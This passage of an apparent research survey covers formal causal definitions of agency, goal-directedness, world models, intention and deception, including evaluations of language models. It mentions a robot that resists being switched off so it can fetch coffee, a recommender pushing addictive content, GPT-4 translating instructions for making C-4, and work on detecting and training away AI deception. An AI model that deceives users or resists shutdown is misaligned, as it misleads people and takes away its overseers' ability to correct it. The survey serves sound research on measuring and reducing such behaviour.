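Whether something is an agent also depends on what else is in the model. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing only correctness makes it the utility. Each answer is reasonable, since somebody designed the thermometer for a purpose.

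Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use this result in a broader argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that calling something an agent requires choosing where its boundary lies, which variables can count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later. Under their view, some choices could still be better than others, for example because they lead to better predictions.

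The algorithm can miscount agents even when the variables are sensible. If a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer, and both have the same utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent because it distinguishes agents by their utilities. It can also miss an agent that affects its own utility only through how someone else responds to its policy. Both cases violate the first of the five assumptions.

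Another problem is distinguishing mechanisms from ordinary variables. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues show that essentially the same mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. Repeated games partly solve this problem, because a mechanism in them is whatever stays the same from round to round.

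### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues avoid labelling mechanisms and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), returns to Dennett's original criterion of how well a goal predicts behaviour. For each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a clumsy pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. They then take the policy π′ from this range that best predicts the system's actual policy π:

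MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(d | pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ],

where the sum has one term for each decision D, d is the action taken and n_D is the number of available actions. The second logarithm is the score of a purely random guess, so MEG measures how much better the goal predicts behaviour than chance does. For a single decision, the candidate policies have the form

π′(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

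where s is what the system observes. A β of zero means random behaviour, and a larger β means more reliable pursuit of the goal.

Suppose a mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives an 80% probability of moving towards the cheese, which requires β = log 2. The prediction's average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because β can be negative.

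Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If the goal is unknown, one can search for the utility function with the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they raised the share of random actions in an otherwise optimal policy from 10% to 90%, the score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008. They also gave optimal policies wider goals:

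| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score when the goal is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a wide goal is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to reach it, because more policies succeed. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looks aimed at only those squares. The search uses a neural network and may miss the best utility function, which probably explains why the search's score for the one-square goal is lower than the score for the actual reward.

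These experiments are tiny, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. It also requires running different policies in the environment. The choice of variables matters here too, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal can be to take exactly the actions it takes. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little.

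MEG also lacks the main advantage of the adaptation test, because it measures behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. If we modelled the rock's size as a decision and only one size fitted the pipe, the rock would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might solve this problem, but they leave that to future work.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples seem weak. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. MEG gives zero here, which seems right. Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The grid-world results illustrate this difficulty, since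 the agent's behaviour fits a narrow goal better than the wider one it was optimising.

### Goal-directedness in language models

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which says little about whether it was trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

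(actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

They estimate those abilities from subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. If random choices gave a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's measuring ability gave an 18 cm one, the model would score 2/3 for building a 17 cm tower.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The tests also cover only the goal in the prompt, and a model that stops early may be pursuing another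 goal learned in training, such as brevity.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activations. The agent handled changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. This suggests it adapts to some changes without retraining, but less reliably than the perfect optimisers in Kenton and colleagues' theorem.

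### What an adaptive agent must have learned

Adapting well to many changes requires knowledge of how the world works. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent acts optimally after every change in a large class, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. The class contains all "local" interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, and all random mixtures of them. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, one can recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small.

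The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and we want to know the probability r that it is on the right. We tell the agent that we will move the cheese to the left with probability λ and otherwise leave it alone. As λ increases, the agent should switch its guess from right to left when (1 − λ)r = 1/2. If it switches at λ = 4/9, r must be 0.9. Richens and Everitt use many such switches to recover a whole causal model.

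One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting on patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This includes the cheese-guessing game but not the mouse on the ice, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also requires much more adaptation than Kenton and colleagues' definition, which can count a system as an agent if it adapts to a single change. A simple agent may therefore know very little about the causal structure of its world.

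Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent can complete sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

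For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. Agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some of them.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result that world models are necessary as a reason to train language models to predict their environments. The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to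 plan.

Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. Once somebody intervenes on one of them, the agent needs to know which is the cause.

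## Intention and deception defined by how behaviour would change

An agent can be identified by asking how a system would behave in different circumstances. Belardinelli and his co-authors use the same kind of question to define what an agent believes, what it intends and whether it deceives anyone.

In their 2024 paper on intention, Ward and colleagues explain why they define intention by behaviour. Machine-learning researchers often avoid words like "intends" because people disagree about whether software has mental states. Some write instead that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, but it isn't clear exactly what this means. Researchers can test a behavioural definition without settling whether software has mental states. Older logics of belief, desire and intention usually treat intention as primitive, so they don't explain what makes an outcome intended, and they are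 hard to combine with statistical learning.

The first attempt, in 2022, did not use belief or intention. Ward and colleagues said that an agent has an incentive to deceive another if it gains from influencing the other's decision and the other would act differently if it could see the truth. Under this broad definition, a system could have this incentive even if it misled a human only as a side effect of making accurate predictions, or if it denied a human access to information that the system itself lacked. The 2023 definition is narrower because it requires intention.

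### Bluffing in a war game

The 2023 definition follows the philosopher Thomas Carson, who defines deceiving people as intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance, the philosophical term for acting as though one were certain. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. To check this, one compares the game with a version in which the agent can see whether φ is true.

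A signaller S then deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Their example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, knows which, and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. It gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type:

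| Signaller | Choice | Payoff if the target attacks | Payoff if the target holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | 1 | 3 |
| Strong | Retreat | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Defend | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Retreat | 1 | 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get 1 by retreating and being attacked. The target learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, so it gets 0.9 on average by holding back and would get 0.1 by attacking.

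Let φ be the proposition that the signaller is strong. If the target could see the signaller's strength, it would attack only weak signallers. In the equilibrium, it never attacks, so it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and it would act differently if it knew that φ was false. The target therefore believes φ. This belief is false when the signaller is weak, which happens one time in ten.

A weak signaller defends with the intention of preventing an attack. If the target would hold back whatever the signaller did, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would stop bluffing. The third condition also holds because the signaller defends whatever its strength, so its behaviour doesn't depend on φ. A weak signaller who defends therefore deceives the target. Compared with defending only when strong, bluffing raises the signaller's expected payoff from 2.8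 to 2.9 and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9.

An agent can come to believe something in this sense without becoming more confident that it is true. Suppose the signaller always defends, and attacking a weak signaller were worth 10 to the target instead of 1. Attacking would then yield 1 on average and holding back 0.9, so the target would attack. It would now count as believing that the signaller is weak, although the evidence is the same and the probability of weakness is still only 10%. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion when agents want to influence each other's behaviour, but acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise.

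### Honest mistakes and two weak points

Two other examples show what the conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and another submarine forms a false belief. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's decision but not to cause this mistake, so the first condition fails. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls it in, and the player believes him. The third condition fails because the umpire also believes the call and would have called the ball out had he known.

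The first condition concerns the target's decision, whereas Carson's definition concerns the false belief, so a signaller can meet all three conditions without causing the false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper offers a genuine discount on umbrellas every day. A customer buys one because it is cheap and because she wrongly thinks that it will rain, and would not have bought it for either reason alone. The shopkeeper did nothing to make her expect rain, but he has seen the forecast and knows that it will stay dry. He intends the purchase, she has a false belief, and his behaviour doesn't depend on the weather, so all three conditions hold. Ward and colleagues comment that the target must be "caused" to have the false belief, but the condition as written doesn't require this. Requiring the signaller to intend the belief itself would be closer to Carson. But belief here is defined by comparing two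 versions of a game, so it isn't a variable that one could hold fixed to see whether the signaller would still act.

The third condition has a different problem. A weak signaller in the war game sees its own type but ignores it, so it counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, which gives the right result in that game. But a car dealer might sincerely and wrongly think that a car is sound, and have praised it even if he hadn't thought so. His praise doesn't depend on the car's condition, so he doesn't count as believing that it is sound. The definition therefore makes him a deceiver, although in Carson's sense he is honestly mistaken, like the umpire.

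In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the three conditions into a program that checks every possible setting of a game's random inputs. They used it to compare two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. One removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. The other, called shielding, accepts a better policy only if it passes the check.

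Both methods produced the honest policy in the war game. In a second game, the target bets on a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually earns something if the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Shielding found the best honest policy. Removing the signaller's influence left the signaller with nothing to learn, because it could earn only through the target's bet. The exhaustive check is possible only in tiny games, and it also assumes that the target's policy is fixed and that a safe policy is available at the start.

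### When an outcome is intended

The deception definition drew its account of intention from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The basic idea is that you intend an outcome if you would have acted differently had your action made no difference to it. In 2024 Ward and colleagues revised this account for models with one agent and one decision, so their version doesn't yet cover the two-agent games in which deception happens.

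In the revised version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another policy would make that policy at least as good as the one the agent chose. Suppose Bob gains 40 by burning down his garage, which is worth 60 to him, to collect 100 in insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would earn him 100, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still earn him nothing, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

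Formally, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from a chosen reference set. The agent intentionally causes the values of the variables in a set Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}],

where U is total utility. The right-hand side is what π̂ would earn if, in the random settings W, the variables in Y took the values that π would have given them. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if we remove anything from them. Guaranteeing both the insurance and the burnt car would satisfy the inequality for Bob, but the insurance is enough, so minimality excludes the car.

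An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose Alice gives 60 to charity, and values helping people, looking generous and the tax deduction at 40 each. Giving is worth 120 − 60 = 60 to her. If one benefit were guaranteed even when she kept her money, keeping it would be worth only 40, but if any two were guaranteed, it would be worth 80 and she would stop giving. Each benefit belongs to a minimal pair that would change her decision, so she intends each of them. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is in no such pair.

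The settings W matter because an agent may cause an outcome deliberately in some situations and by luck in others. Suppose a recommender system earns a reward of 1 whenever a user watches. Half of users like comedy and half like drama, but everyone watches addictive content, and the system always shows that. What the system intends depends on the reference set, which contains the alternative policies it is compared with. Compared with always showing comedy, it intentionally causes only the drama lovers to watch, since the others would have watched anyway. It intends nothing when compared with a policy of matching each user's taste, which earns just as much.

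This definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome. The law also recognises indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, but the definition does not count those deaths as intended.

The 2024 definition covers means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on. But the definition can fail to count the end itself as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying has a utility of -1, good grades have a utility of 10, and the job that follows from them adds another 10. Studying gives her a total of 19. Without studying, a guaranteed job would give her only 10, but guaranteed grades would give her 20, because they lead to the job. Guaranteeing the grades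 is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, and she doesn't count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. The 2024 definition has the same problem if the model has only one utility variable, and separate utilities for the grades and the job would solve it in the same way.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues object mainly to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step, which identifies the particular outcome that an agent "intends to bring about". This outcome must be a possible value of a variable that the agent intends to affect, and no other possible value may give the agent higher expected utility.

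Suppose the recommender's users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system because it earns the most. The system cannot make them fall asleep, but it does intend to affect whether they watch. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, it therefore intends to bring about watching only when the user is asleep, and not when its addictive content has worked. Under the 2024 definition, the system intends to bring about watching when its content has worked but not when the user is asleep, because guaranteeing an outcome that would have happened anyway gives no other policy an advantage.

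Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipated this objection. They say their definition best fits the ordinary use of "intends" when actions have nearly certain results. Otherwise "hopes" is often the better word, as for someone who buys a lottery ticket, and it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes as intended. The objection still matters for the 2023 definition of deception, under which agents also intend the best possible outcome of a variable they influence.

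Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. Roughly, this means that the outcome would not have happened without the decision, perhaps with some other facts held fixed. An agent therefore cannot intend to cause an outcome it thinks it cannot affect. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, nervously loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to cause it this way because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

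The instrumental control incentive concerns whether control over a variable would matter to an optimal agent. Intention has the same graphical test, but it concerns why an agent chose its policy.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Since it is hard to inspect an AI system's model of the world, Ward and colleagues add a purely behavioural definition. Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system adopts in environment M. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if

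Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W}),

which means that it changes its policy when somebody guarantees the outcome. Y and W must again be minimal.

The two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally after every intervention and chooses π over the alternative policy π̂ only when π is strictly better. Suppose the agent follows π but switches to π̂ once the outcomes of π are guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't change the expected utility of π, so if the agent is optimal, π̂ must now have at least as much expected utility, which is the inequality above. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If the guarantee makes π̂ strictly better, an optimal agent must switch. If it makes the two policies equally good, the agent switches by the second assumption. Without that assumption, someone who waters her plants to make them grow might keep watering them out of habit even when they would grow anyway.

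Real systems are not perfectly optimal and can change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the guaranteed outcome. The behavioural definition may then attribute intentions they do not have.

Ward and colleagues first applied this definition of intention to other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the end. They kept running even when researchers put the coin directly in front of them, so they hadn't intended to get it. Agents trained with coins in many places did change their route, which indicates that they intended to get the coin. However, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agents' behaviour. Ruling it out as one reason among several would require testing every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues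 consider infeasible.

Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple but stopped once the user mentioned a banana. With only a few sample conversations, these tests mainly illustrate the method.

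In the most revealing case, the method may have failed. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed.

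Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis and the result is wrong. Or it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the subject, in which case they think the translation may have been intentional. Even then, the refusal is poor evidence of this, since GPT-4 refused because its priorities had shifted, not because the user already had the knowledge. A better test would name C-4 in both prompts and change only whether the user already knows how to make it.

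This difficulty is general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A sentence meant only to guarantee an outcome may therefore also change what the model believes or which role it is playing.

### Later work on language models

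Researchers still do not agree on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell", and lists the 2024 definition as one of several competing definitions.

Many recent studies of deception leave intention out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites earlier work by Ward and colleagues but drops intention because it is unsettled whether the concept is useful for language models. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) considers only whether a signal systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions causal games as background but measures deception in the game Among Us by its effect on outcomes. These measures are easier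 to apply and may be enough to reduce harm. For example, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that training models on a measure of how far they distort the listener's beliefs significantly reduced deception.

Broad behavioural definitions of deception cannot distinguish a model that repeats a common misconception from one that states the same falsehood because it will mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that they are too coarse for this, though still useful for classifying risks. Ward and colleagues' test targets this difference by checking whether the model would still make the statement if the listener were going to do what the model wanted anyway. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also treats intention as part of deception, but starts from a psychological definition of human deception and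 uses separate metrics for deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to an algorithm's architecture rather than to the trained system, so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for building the algorithm that way. This may help hold developers responsible, but it does not establish what the trained system intends.

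Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose giving a system a score from 0 to 4 for each of five properties, then averaging the scores. The properties are purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. They estimate an average of about 3 for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, but have not yet tested the method on real systems. Such a score might help people decide how much supervision the assistant needs, but it would not show whether the assistant added a particular clause in order to disadvantage one of the parties. The causal definition is meant to answer questions of that kind.
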